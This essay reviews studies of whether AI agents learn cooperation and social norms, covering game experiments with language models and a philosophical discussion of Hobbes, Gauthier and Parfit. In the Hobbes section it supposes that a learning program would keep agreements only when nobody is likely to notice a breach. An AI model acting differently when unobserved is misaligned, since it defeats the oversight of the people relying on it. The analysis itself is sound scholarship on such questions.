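*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) casts doubt on whether learners can pick up norms from rewards or examples at all. In the study, 96 people played a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Both players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they speed up or slow down. The first to cross gets 50 more. If they collide, the car's player ends with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

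Yang and colleagues compared the human games with high joint scores to those with low ones and found three differences. In the high-scoring games, it soon became clear who would go first (outcome predictability), one player pressed ahead while the other gave way (value alignment), and the player with the better starting position or speed usually went first (advantage awareness). The researchers found a way to measure each of these principles.

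They then trained two agents by reinforcement learning. The first received rewards based on the task alone. The second also lost reward when the outcome stayed uncertain for too long or when the two players' priorities failed to complement each other, and gained reward when the expected joint score rose. By the end of training, the estimated chance of a collision was about 15 per cent for the first agent and 5 per cent for the second. The second agent also had the highest individual and joint scores in a tournament of ten programs.

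Yang and colleagues conclude that agents cannot recover the norms of good coordination from task rewards or imitation alone, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The agent trained on task reward had rather good scores of its own in the tournament, and its joint scores were low largely because it lowered its partners' scores. It had learned to be pushy, which its reward encouraged. The other agent's reward added the three principles, but it also included the partner's welfare and counted the risk of a collision twice as heavily, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

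The training partners were also frozen copies of earlier programs. They could brake or accelerate in response to the agent, but they never learned from its conduct, and each game was independent, so no partner could refuse to cooperate with it in the next one. In earlier experiments with reward, cooperation depended on partners who could respond in these ways, and Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned norms because others punished them. The pedestrian study therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent could learn to be considerate from partners who remember and respond.

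The evidence on imitation is also mixed. Networks that copied human players did worse than a network that copied a language model prompted with the three principles. But the network that copied only the best human games did worse than those that copied a wider selection. Yang and colleagues think this is because the best games didn't show how people recover when an encounter starts badly, so the problem is partly a shortage of suitable examples.

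The principles were useful. When the network that copied the prompted model played against people, the pair's joint score was 43 per cent higher than when two people played each other, and nearly four times as high as when the network had copied the same model without the principles. The human partners benefited too. In this case, however, the researchers inferred the principles from thousands of games and gave them to the machine.

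### Agreeing on a rule without a payoff table

Language models can propose rules in words, so researchers can let them make their own norms. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) put groups of models in charge of a shared stock of fish. Each agent decides how much effort to put into fishing, eats a fixed amount and may punish another agent at some loss to itself. Nobody gives the agents a payoff table or tells them how the stock grows, so they have to infer the consequences of fishing from their own results and from short reports on how some of the others did. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a rule for the group, and the agents vote. The winning rule appears in everyone's instructions for the next round.

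What the right rule is depends on how fast the fish multiply. Between rounds, a remaining stock *R* grows by

*r* × *R* × (1 − *R*/*K*)

where *K* is the most fish the lake can support and *r* is the growth rate. Growth is greatest when the lake is half full. The agents can then take 5 per cent of *K* in every round if *r* is 0.2, as in the study's harsh lake, and 15 per cent if *r* is 0.6, as in its rich one. A limit that suits one lake would either waste fish or destroy the stock in the other.

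The researchers gave each agent an initial belief, either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish, and counted the rounds, up to 50, until the fish stock collapsed or an agent starved. In the harsh lake, groups of larger models lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while groups of smaller models collapsed early either way. In the rich lake, some altruistic groups of smaller models fished so little that an agent starved. Groups of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, often lasted close to 50 rounds there. They kept adjusting their target and cautiously raised it late in the run. Groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 adopted a cautious rule early, hardly changed it, and lasted about 30 rounds.

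Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up for three of the models. Groups lasted about 16 rounds on average when agents could neither vote on a rule nor see how others were doing. They lasted about 18 rounds when agents could only see how others were doing, and about 27 when they could only vote. Seeing who was successful helped little by itself, perhaps because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock collapses. Groups of agents that started out selfish lasted 38 rounds with only the vote. An explicit rule therefore helped more than imitation, though the exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs.

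DeepSeek-R1's adjustments are the best evidence here that agents worked out a rule from experience. The evidence is weaker for the other models. In the rich lake, the underlying model accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in survival, and the agents' initial beliefs for about 2 per cent. If a group settles on caution in the first rounds and keeps to it, its rule may come more from the model's training than from what happened in the lake. Hiding the payoffs prevents a model from calculating the answer in advance, but a model trained on text about overfishing can still recognise the situation.

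## Whether language models recall cooperation or work it out

A model that can recognise a story about overfishing can also recognise the prisoner's dilemma. Its training text includes accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, lecture notes on tit for tat and many worked examples with the same four payoffs. When it cooperates, it may be repeating a move it associates with the game, applying a principle it has read, or working out its best move from the payoffs and its partner's moves. All three can lead to the same moves in the standard game.

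Searching the training data won't show whether a model recalled the value of cooperation or worked it out, because the data contains both the principle and the evidence for it. The study with influence functions covered facts and mathematics rather than conduct. Researchers therefore rely mostly on how models play games. The most informative games are those where recalling an answer and working it out give different results.

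### Unfamiliar opponents and written explanations

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, argue that models reason about the game. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them with models from OpenAI and Google playing against ten hand-written strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner nothing. The model was given these payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after each round. It then wrote a short explanation and chose a move. The models made nearly 32,000 moves this way.

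Payne and Alloui-Cros give several reasons for their conclusion. The models played opponents that the literature does not cover, including other language models. Each model had its own style of play, although all were presumably trained on much the same literature. Some adapted to the expected length of the match, and their explanations were closely related to their moves. The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

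| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The models' play against unfamiliar opponents is weak evidence that they worked out cooperation for themselves, because a player can use a familiar strategy against a new opponent. Tit for tat depends only on the partner's last move, so a model that had merely read Axelrod's advice could follow it against anyone. The models did draw some conclusions about particular opponents. In one match, Gemini identified that its partner had been alternating between cooperation and defection, and correctly predicted a defection next. It could only have learned this pattern from the partner's moves. But it also gave a standard textbook argument, which it could have recalled, that defecting would earn more in that round whatever the partner did.

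Gemini's switch to defection in short matches is better evidence. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and the chance of another round is δ. Cooperating brings 3 points a round, while defecting brings 5 once and 1 a round afterwards. Cooperating is better if

3/(1 − δ) > 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ > 1/2

In the three kinds of match, δ was 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so Gemini mostly cooperated where cooperation could be worthwhile and defected where it could not. However, "cooperate in long games and defect in short ones" is a standard lesson, which a model can follow without taking the payoffs into account. All the tournaments used the same four payoffs, so the results cannot show whether Gemini considered them. If a lone defector earned 3.2 points instead of 5, the threshold would fall to about 0.09, and cooperating with this partner would be worthwhile even in the shortest matches.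 A model that had learned only the lesson about length would still defect in those matches.

The differences in style show that the models weren't all copying the same strategy. In the tournament with the longest matches, Gemini cooperated after only 3 per cent of the rounds in which its partner had exploited it, and GPT-4o mini after 16 per cent. But developers finetune their models differently, which could make some lean more towards kindness than others. Such a leaning would also explain why GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the shortest matches, where cooperation made least sense.

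Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the models' explanations. After a partner defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76 per cent of the time when their explanation discussed the partner's strategy, and never when it did not. The researchers conclude that a model makes its decision by writing the explanation. The correlation fits this view, but the same cause might lead a model both to retaliate and to mention the partner. Experimenters could distinguish the two possibilities by editing an explanation before the model chooses its move.

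One of Gemini's mistakes supports the researchers' view. Explaining a move in a match with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of the correct 1.33. It then cooperated, which it hardly ever did in such matches, so the wrong figure probably influenced the move. But in the same explanation Gemini named tit for tat, noted its record of success and praised it as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", the words that Axelrod made famous. Gemini seems to have recalled a principle and then used a faulty calculation to decide whether it applied.

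### Games in which the remembered answer no longer pays

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) presents SILICA, an audit that does change the payoffs. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, completed 9,115 runs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, several bargaining games, a number-guessing game and a game about choosing names. Each game appeared in its usual form, with a new cover story and the same payoffs, and with both the story and the numbers changed. A further version changed the payoffs so that the result known from human experiments was no longer advantageous.

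The clearest test uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder accepts, they split the points as proposed. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Accepting any offer earns the responder more than refusing it, but people often refuse offers below about a third of the points. In a changed version, a responder who refuses gets 40 points. A responder who wants the most points should now refuse any offer below 40, while one who repeats the human pattern will start accepting at about 30.

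These two responders behave differently only when the offer is between about 30 and 40 points. In the original design, the same model also played the proposer, and seven of nine models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of nine offers between 10 and 50 points, including two in that range (33 and 37). Every model faced the same decisions, with and without the 40 points for refusing.

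By his count, only one of the twelve models set its threshold, roughly the highest offer it refuses, where the payoffs required. That model, R1-Distill, is a small one trained to reason at length. It refused offers of up to 37 points in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted those of 40 or more. The next table shows how the thresholds of five other models changed.

| Model | Refusing pays nothing | Refusing pays 40 |
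|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |

Qwen3-32B is the best candidate for a model that recalled an answer. It began refusing low offers only when refusing earned points, so it responded to the change, but its threshold matched the human one, and it accepted 33 and 37 points when refusing would have earned 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40. People refuse such offers, so this isn't recall of the human result either. Two other models refused nearly everything, even when refusing earned nothing. If the researcher had looked only at how often models refused in the changed game, a model that refuses everything would have seemed to be following the payoffs.

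The count of one in twelve may be slightly too low. Bin Tareaf classes Qwen2.5-7B as having moved only part of the way, but a responder gets 40 points whether it accepts or refuses an offer of 40, so the model's threshold of 40 would earn as many points as R1-Distill's. Even so, most of the models did not act on the fact that 37 is less than 40, which is all a responder needs to notice.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the changed payoffs made cooperation the better move in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of tenth rounds. Defecting in a known last round is textbook advice for the usual game, but here it gained the model nothing, so the model was probably following that advice. Three of the ten models with usable results defected in the final round without any incentive. Qwen3-32B's cooperation in the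 first nine rounds does not show that it had understood the new payoffs, because it also cooperated 95 per cent of the time under the old ones.

Other results are hard to explain as recall. In public goods experiments, people typically contribute about half their points at first and less in later rounds. Eight of eleven models contributed close to the human level in the first round, but only one model then reduced its contributions, and seven raised them. A model recalling the published results would have reproduced the decline, which is at least as well known as the starting level. Whether a model could name the game when asked also did not predict how it would behave.

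Some behaviour depended on neither payoffs nor published results. When Bin Tareaf listed the two moves of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, with every word and payoff unchanged, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points, from 85 per cent to about 27. Llama-3.1's fell by 40 points. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, which a researcher might consider neutral, reduced its cooperation by 99 points. Changes to the information in the prompt had a significant effect more often, in 56 of 111 comparisons, compared with 8 of 71 for changes of form alone. But anyone who tested Qwen3-14B with a single prompt could have concluded either that it had learned the value of cooperation or that it had not, depending on the order of the moves.

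The audit is a single-author preprint, and no independent analyst has checked its code. All the models had at most 32 billion weights, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode, so the evidence for reasoning comes only from R1-Distill, which completed only part of the tests. The results therefore apply to small models that mostly answered without much deliberation, and do not show how the largest commercial models would respond to the same changes.

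### The same game in different units

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models, three of them small, cheap versions. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma about a police interrogation. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by the same number, using ten values between 0.01 and 1,000.

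Multiplying all the penalties by the same number should make no difference to a player who cares only about minimising the penalty. The thresholds for cooperation in the repeated game are ratios of payoffs, so the multiplier cancels out. With penalties a hundred times larger, a player would save a hundred times as much by defecting and lose a hundred times as much to retaliation. Yet all five models changed how often they cooperated when the multiplier changed.

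| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Larger penalties moved the models in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and cooperated when they were ordinary, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as the penalties grew. An average over the five models would hide most of this difference.

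The results count against simple versions of both explanations. A model that recognised the game and repeated a stored answer would cooperate equally often at every scale, and so would one that calculated its best move from the penalties. Perhaps the models did something in between, such as recalling different associations for penalties of 0.02 and 2,000. They may also have responded to the size of the numbers. Human cooperation can change with the stakes too, though usually only modestly.

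With the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more often when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every penalty size. Han and colleagues leave the cause open. The police story may be one reason, because a "cooperative" suspect usually helps the police, which in the classic version of the game means betraying the other suspect. But this would not explain why Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative once the penalties were larger.

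Multiplying the payoffs doesn't change the right answer, so it can show that a model is inconsistent. Unlike the 40 points for refusing an offer, it can't show whether a model would abandon a remembered answer that was no longer the best one. Testing that in the larger models would require games whose best move has changed.

### Do populations of models form their own conventions?

A similar dispute concerns conventions, such as which name a group uses for something. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, reported that groups of language models develop shared conventions without central coordination. In their experiments, randomly paired agents played the naming game, in which each agent chooses a name and both are rewarded if the names match. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters. The researchers also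 found that a small minority committed to a different name could overturn the established one once the minority was large enough, as happens in experiments with people.

Barrie and Törnberg replied the same year in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models might have recognised a famous experiment and reproduced its outcome. An observer would see the same behaviour whether the models did this or worked the outcome out themselves. Ashery and colleagues answered that this is a real risk in such studies but does not rule out group dynamics that go beyond the training data.

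A model that has read about the naming game may know that everyone ends up using the same name, but it can't learn from the literature which name they will choose from a new list. So recognizing the game isn't enough for the agents to agree, and they must also either adjust to one another or share a preference from the start. Copies of one model may well share a preference, because they have the same weights.

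Bin Tareaf's version of the game had 24 agents and ten names. Six models reached a convention within 50 encounters, the earliest point at which his rule could detect one. He kept detailed records for five of them, and in these all of the first 20 encounters were matches on the first name in the list. He at first concluded that the agents were retrieving the convention rather than negotiating it.

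He then realised that every agent had seen the names in the same order. His software had also counted any unreadable reply as a vote for the first name. So he gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with random names. The five models still converged on the same name as before, but they now needed between 75 and 129 encounters. Of the eight models he tested this way, seven reached a convention in every run. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

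Part of the original agreement therefore came from the order of the list. Since the five models kept choosing the same name after he shuffled it, they must also have preferred the name itself. The agents settled their remaining disagreements by interacting, but still much faster than in a standard simulation, where agents start without preferences and typically need about 2,000 encounters.

This supports Ashery and colleagues' claim that interaction matters, while the shared preferences support the suspicion that much of the agreement existed before the agents met. Neither result shows that the models remembered the experiment. The minority needed to overturn a convention also differed from the human study, which is further evidence that the models weren't replaying it. That minority was between 21 and 25 per cent in the human study, but fell outside that range in all seven models for which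 Bin Tareaf could estimate it. However, rewarding agents for choosing different names did not reverse the tendency to form conventions. In the audit, this counts as robustness, though it could also mean that the agents largely ignored the reward.

### When a longer record reduces cooperation

A model that has read about cooperation can still learn from the game it is playing, because the prompt includes earlier rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (May 2026) tested the effect of showing a model more of these rounds, varying the number in the prompt from none to 80. Two or three copies of a model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. The researchers told the models to maximise their long-term reward and to reason in writing before each move.

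Seven models played four games, and in 18 of the 28 combinations cooperation fell as the visible history grew. This effect has been called the memory curse. In a public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B contributed 75 per cent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 4 per cent when it could see 80. The prisoner's dilemma was largely an exception. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in it if they could see at least one past round, however long the history. Cooperation fell from 92 to 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 97 to 85 per cent for Mistral-7B.

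The steady cooperators may have learned from experience that cooperation paid, or they may have known the advice for this famous game and followed it throughout. They played against copies that also cooperated, so they had no reason to change. Their cooperation was conditional, though. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 3 per cent of the time with no visible history and 100 per cent with one visible round. It may have treated an empty record as a sign that the game would not be repeated.

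Liu and colleagues then investigated why longer records reduced cooperation. In the trust game, in which players can gain by investing in each other but risk getting nothing back, they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. This restored much of the cooperation, so the models had been responding to what was in the record and not merely to its length. When the researchers paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80, the agent with the longer record cooperated less.

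Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In one game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its move, but cooperated 7 per cent of the time when it had to reason first. Models often used the extra space to list past defections. Payne and Alloui-Cros treated written reasoning as a sign of strategic skill. Here too it seems to have affected the decision, but it helped to end cooperation that would have been beneficial.

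### How further training changes the response

*COOPSHIFT*, an October 2026 follow-up by Liu, Du and colleagues, examines when in training models acquire this tendency. The researchers tested seven families of open models, each at three stages. A base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised finetuning then trains it on examples of good answers, and further training rewards answers that people prefer or that meet some other standard. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas and were shown either the last two rounds or the last 40.

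The first column of figures in the table shows averages across six games. The other columns show how often models contributed in the public goods game with 40 visible rounds, when every player, including the contributor, received 0.8 or 0.4 points for each point contributed.

| Stage | Change in cooperation from 2 to 40 visible rounds | Contributions at a return of 0.8 | Contributions at a return of 0.4 |
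|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | 60% | 57% |
| After supervised finetuning | −8.1 points | 43% | 34% |
| After further training | −10.9 points | 42% | 31% |

At both later stages, all seven families cooperated less with the longer record, and in six of them cooperation fell more than it did in the base model. Most of this difference appeared after supervised finetuning. The fall then grew from 8.1 to 10.9 points, but this increase is less certain because the families varied a great deal.

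Base models may have resisted the memory curse partly because many of them responded little to the game, so their resistance does not show that they learn better from experience. Their contributions hardly changed when the cost of contributing tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 points. In a donation game, they cooperated about 54 per cent of the time, close to chance, whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. Two of the seven base models did cooperate noticeably less with a longer record. The later models responded more to both the payoffs and the past.

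Models at different stages of training also produced different histories when they played, so Liu and colleagues gave the supervised-finetuned and further-trained models the same records from earlier public goods games and compared their choices with and without the records. When another round was very likely, seeing the record reduced the finetuned models' contributions by 16 points and the further-trained models' by 22. Records also reduced contributions in a round described as the last, when a player who wanted only points would have contributed nothing anyway.

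A model's answer to a single question can be a poor guide to this behaviour. When asked for one decision in a public goods game with no history, the further-trained models contributed 9 percentage points more often than the finetuned ones, but in repeated play with 40 visible rounds, they contributed about 1 percentage point less often. These are averages, and the results differed greatly between model families.

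### Failed learning or a sound response to evidence

Part of the memory curse is a reasonable response to evidence. A partner who has defected in many of the last 40 rounds will probably defect again, and cooperating with a committed defector only loses points. Grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, can be a best reply to itself when players value future rounds enough. In the experiment with invented records, models also cooperated more when the evidence was better, as a learner should. People can react similarly. In an experiment that both groups of researchers cite, players who saw a moderate amount of history cooperated more than those who saw a long history.

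A longer record can also reduce cooperation without changing what a model has learned. Suppose two players cooperate only if they see no defection in the record, and each defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds. If they have otherwise cooperated, a record of two rounds (four moves) has a 96 per cent chance of containing no defections. With 40 rounds (80 moves), the chance falls to 45 per cent. The players follow the same rule in both cases, but each accident remains visible for more rounds in the longer record.

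This is a poor rule, however, and the models could have found a better one from the information they had, which showed that mutual defection earned less than mutual cooperation in each round and that the game would almost certainly continue. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51 to 10 per cent when Liu and colleagues increased the visible history from two rounds to 80, and its reward fell by about 40 per cent. A learner seeking a higher reward could have tried cooperating again for a few rounds to see whether its partner would respond. By that standard, the models learned correctly that their partners were defecting but failed to learn how to restore cooperation. They may have had little chance to learn this, since a record full of defection contains few examples of cooperation being restored.

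Like GPT-6 Astra in the ARC games, these models kept the same weights while they played, so one that had spent 500 rounds in mutual defection would begin the next game with the tendencies it had before those rounds. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues changed a model's weights by finetuning Mistral-7B on written reasoning from public goods games, choosing passages that considered the long term. With 80 visible rounds, its contributions in that game rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent. It also cooperated far more in the three other games, although the training data included none of them and the moves had different names there. The researchers did not select the passages by the moves they led to, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned mainly to cooperate. It also played only against copies of itself, which cooperated in return. Testing it against a partner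 who kept defecting would show whether it had learned when cooperation is worthwhile or only to cooperate more.

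## Whether learning that cooperation pays amounts to valuing it

A machine could learn exactly when cooperation is worthwhile and still not value it. Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which something has because of what it brings, from final value, which it has for its own sake. A train ticket, for example, has instrumental value because it lets someone travel. The Q-learning programs in the donation game cooperated because their estimated rewards for cooperating were higher, and they would have stopped once defecting began to earn more. Some philosophers have tried to get from this kind of cooperation to a moral kind, arguing either that self-interest itself requires people to keep their agreements or that a good enough reasoner would discover moral truths.

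### From "is" to "ought"

In the third book of the *Treatise* (1740), Hume remarked that writers on morality first describe what is the case and then suddenly begin to say what ought to be. He thought that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should explain how it can follow from statements that do not contain it.

A learner in the donation game receives data such as "round 12: both cooperated, 2 points". With a suitable inductive bias, it can infer that cooperating with this partner brings 2 points a round, or that the partner will retaliate after a defection. These conclusions go beyond the data, but they only describe what happens. More rounds would make them more certain but would not establish what the learner ought to do.

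Logicians have found trivial exceptions to the rule that facts alone can't imply what anyone ought to do. Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that a statement implies any "or" statement that includes it. "Cooperating earned 2 points" therefore implies "cooperating earned 2 points or everyone ought to cooperate". But the second statement gives no guidance to someone who accepts the first, because the first makes it true even if nobody ought to cooperate.

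A conditional rule follows from the learner's data and inductive assumptions: if you want the most points over many rounds, cooperate with those who cooperate. Whether this rule is true depends on the partner and the discount factor. Those facts do not supply the aim of getting the most points, which in reinforcement learning comes from the designers' choice of reward. At γ = 0.9, for example, a learner that maximises its points will always cooperate with a tit-for-tat player. If the designers reverse the sign of the reward, a learner that infers the same facts about its partner will always defect.

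John Searle claimed in 1964 that promises are an exception to Hume's point. If Jones says "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars", he has made a promise and so placed himself under an obligation. He is therefore under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Searle argued that these steps require only facts and the meaning of "promise". The usual objection is that "obligation" can either describe how a group treats people who say such words or endorse that treatment. Someone can report that a chess player must move a bishop diagonally without having any reason to play chess. Likewise, a machine that learns from sanctions could infer that the villagers hold Jones to his word, but this would not give it a reason to keep its own word.

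### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

Thomas Hobbes tried to show that self-interest is reason enough to keep covenants. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he introduces a "Foole" who denies that justice exists. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that others call it unjust to break them. But he argues that everyone has to look after their own survival and contentment, so he sees no reason to keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. His strongest example is a man who gains a kingdom by treachery and no longer has to fear anyone.

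Hobbes limits the dispute to covenants that the other party has already performed or that some power can enforce, and he thinks mutual promises without such security bind nobody. He gives two reasons for keeping these covenants. First, an action that can be expected to end in ruin is unwise, even if an unforeseeable accident makes it turn out well. Second, nobody can survive alone where everyone is an enemy, so people need allies. Allies will only mistakenly accept someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive them, and he cannot count on their mistakes. Hobbes argues similarly against seizing a kingdom by rebellion. The rebel cannot reasonably expect to win it, and if he does, he teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

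This is still a conditional rule, and whether it favours cooperation depends on the chance of being caught. If two players cooperate at *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, with γ = 0.9, cooperation from the next round onwards is worth 18 points now. A single secret defection gains 1 point, but if the partner finds out and never cooperates again, the defector loses those 18. Defecting is therefore better if the chance of discovery is below 1 in 18, or about 5.6 per cent. Hobbes could answer that people misjudge such chances, which is a good reason for caution when one mistake could lose a kingdom. A program that has played thousands of rounds may estimate the chances rather well, and it would then learn to keep its agreements except when nobody is likely to notice.

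Hobbes did not call such an agent just. He distinguished a just man, who takes care that all his actions are just, from someone whose actions merely happen to be guiltless. The will of an unjust man, he wrote, is "not framed by the justice, but by the apparent benefit" of what he does. So even if the Foole accepted Hobbes's reply, he would only have a reason to behave like a just man while it suited him.

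### Gauthier's argument for becoming trustworthy

David Gauthier accepted that keeping an agreement can be worse for the person who keeps it, and argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational anyway. He calls someone who takes the best option in every single choice a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who are similarly disposed, even when cheating them would pay. As MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, outlines the argument, it uses instrumental rationality alone to justify moral conduct towards such people. Its steps are roughly these:

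1. A rational agent seeks the greatest expected benefit for itself.
2. Some agreements benefit everyone who takes part, although each party could gain more by breaking its own promise.
3. Others will exclude an agent from these agreements if they can tell that it intends to cheat.
4. It would be best to seem trustworthy and cheat anyway, but people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably.
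5. An agent therefore does better by really becoming trustworthy.
6. If a disposition is rational to have, it is rational to act on it, even when the act itself is costly.

How translucent people must be depends on how many of them are trustworthy. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in a population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser deceives a constrained one. Everyone else defects. In a single donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the average payoffs are

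constrained: 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward: 3*rq*

The constrained maximiser does better if

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(2*r*)

Trustworthy members must recognise one another more than twice as often as cheats deceive them if they make up half the population, and more than six times as often if they make up a tenth. When nobody can read anyone's disposition, *p* and *q* are equal and the condition always fails. Programs could let others inspect their code, which might make them more transparent than people. This would help less with neural networks, because access to the weights is not enough to predict how a network will behave.

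Derek Parfit accepted step 5 for the sake of argument and attacked step 6. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. The first keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave the second, who sensibly protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. By step 6, it would be rational for the second to refuse and die.

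Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. In reply, Parfit added to the example that the disposition had once saved the man's life, so acquiring it had benefited him overall, even though acting on it now would kill him. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition benefit the agent when it acts, but this would undermine his case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits people while they negotiate, but once the other party has done its part, someone who could break a promise quickly and secretly would do better to lose the disposition for a moment.

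Parfit's other main example, taken from Thomas Schelling, distinguishes useful dispositions from rational acts even more sharply. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was too. In Parfit's view, ordinary self-interest already gives people reason to acquire useful dispositions if they can, but it doesn't make every resulting act rational.

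*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) reports that the most doubted part of Gauthier's programme is his view that instrumentally rational agents would choose a disposition that constrains their later choices. It adds that Gauthier does not specify a mechanism by which they could do so. Developers can give a machine such a mechanism by training a model to keep agreements and then fixing its weights, so that it goes on keeping them even when cheating would earn more points. But a program that keeps learning from the points it earns will drop the constraint once it has found that cheating goes unpunished.

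If the constraint holds, an agent's conduct alone may not show whether it values cooperation for its own sake or only for the benefits. Gauthier's agent became trustworthy for the benefits, yet it keeps a particular promise even when doing so leaves it worse off, as would someone who valued promises for their own sake.

### Whether a reasoner could discover moral truths

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit defended moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. He thought that people can discover such truths by reasoning, much as they discover truths in mathematics. Henry Sidgwick had earlier proposed one such truth, that from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. If Parfit was right, a machine that reasoned well enough might work out that its partner's losses count as much as its own, even though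 nothing in the game's scoring implies this.

It is unclear whether experience could provide evidence for moral truths. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that physicists need to assume a proton to explain a track in a cloud chamber, but that we can explain why someone sees cruelty as wrong from their upbringing and psychology, without assuming that it really is wrong. By the same argument, a history of rewards would explain why a machine came to believe that cooperation is good, whether or not it is. Realists such as Nicholas Sturgeon reply that people do explain events by moral facts, for example when they attribute a revolt to the injustice of a regime. Some of these realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, perhaps about what allows people to flourish together. If they are right, a machine could learn moral facts from experience, as it can learn what makes people ill.

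Even so, knowing a moral truth need not motivate the knower. David Brink and others argue that there could be an amoralist, someone who sincerely believes an act is wrong and does not care. Their opponents think such a person has not really made a moral judgement, because judging an act wrong involves some motive to avoid it. The dispute is partly about what to call moral knowledge, and an unmoved machine would behave the same way whichever side is right. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that even if moral truths necessarily motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be excellent at choosing means to its ends and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

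Designers could store the sentence "betrayal is wrong" in a Q-learning program's memory, but the program would still choose its moves by comparing its eight numbers. A more capable learner could use that truth to predict when others will be angry. The truth can guide a machine's conduct in other ways only if something in the machine's design or training connects it to what the machine does.

### The last round as a test

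An observer can test whether cooperation is instrumental by removing its rewards. The last round of a game is enough for this test if the players know it is the last. A player who cares only about points will then defect, as in a single game. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) extends the argument to every round of a donation game with a known end. In the second-to-last round, both players will defect next time whatever happens now, so a player who cooperates gives up *c* points and gains nothing. Repeating this step for each earlier round, called backward induction, leads to defection from the start.

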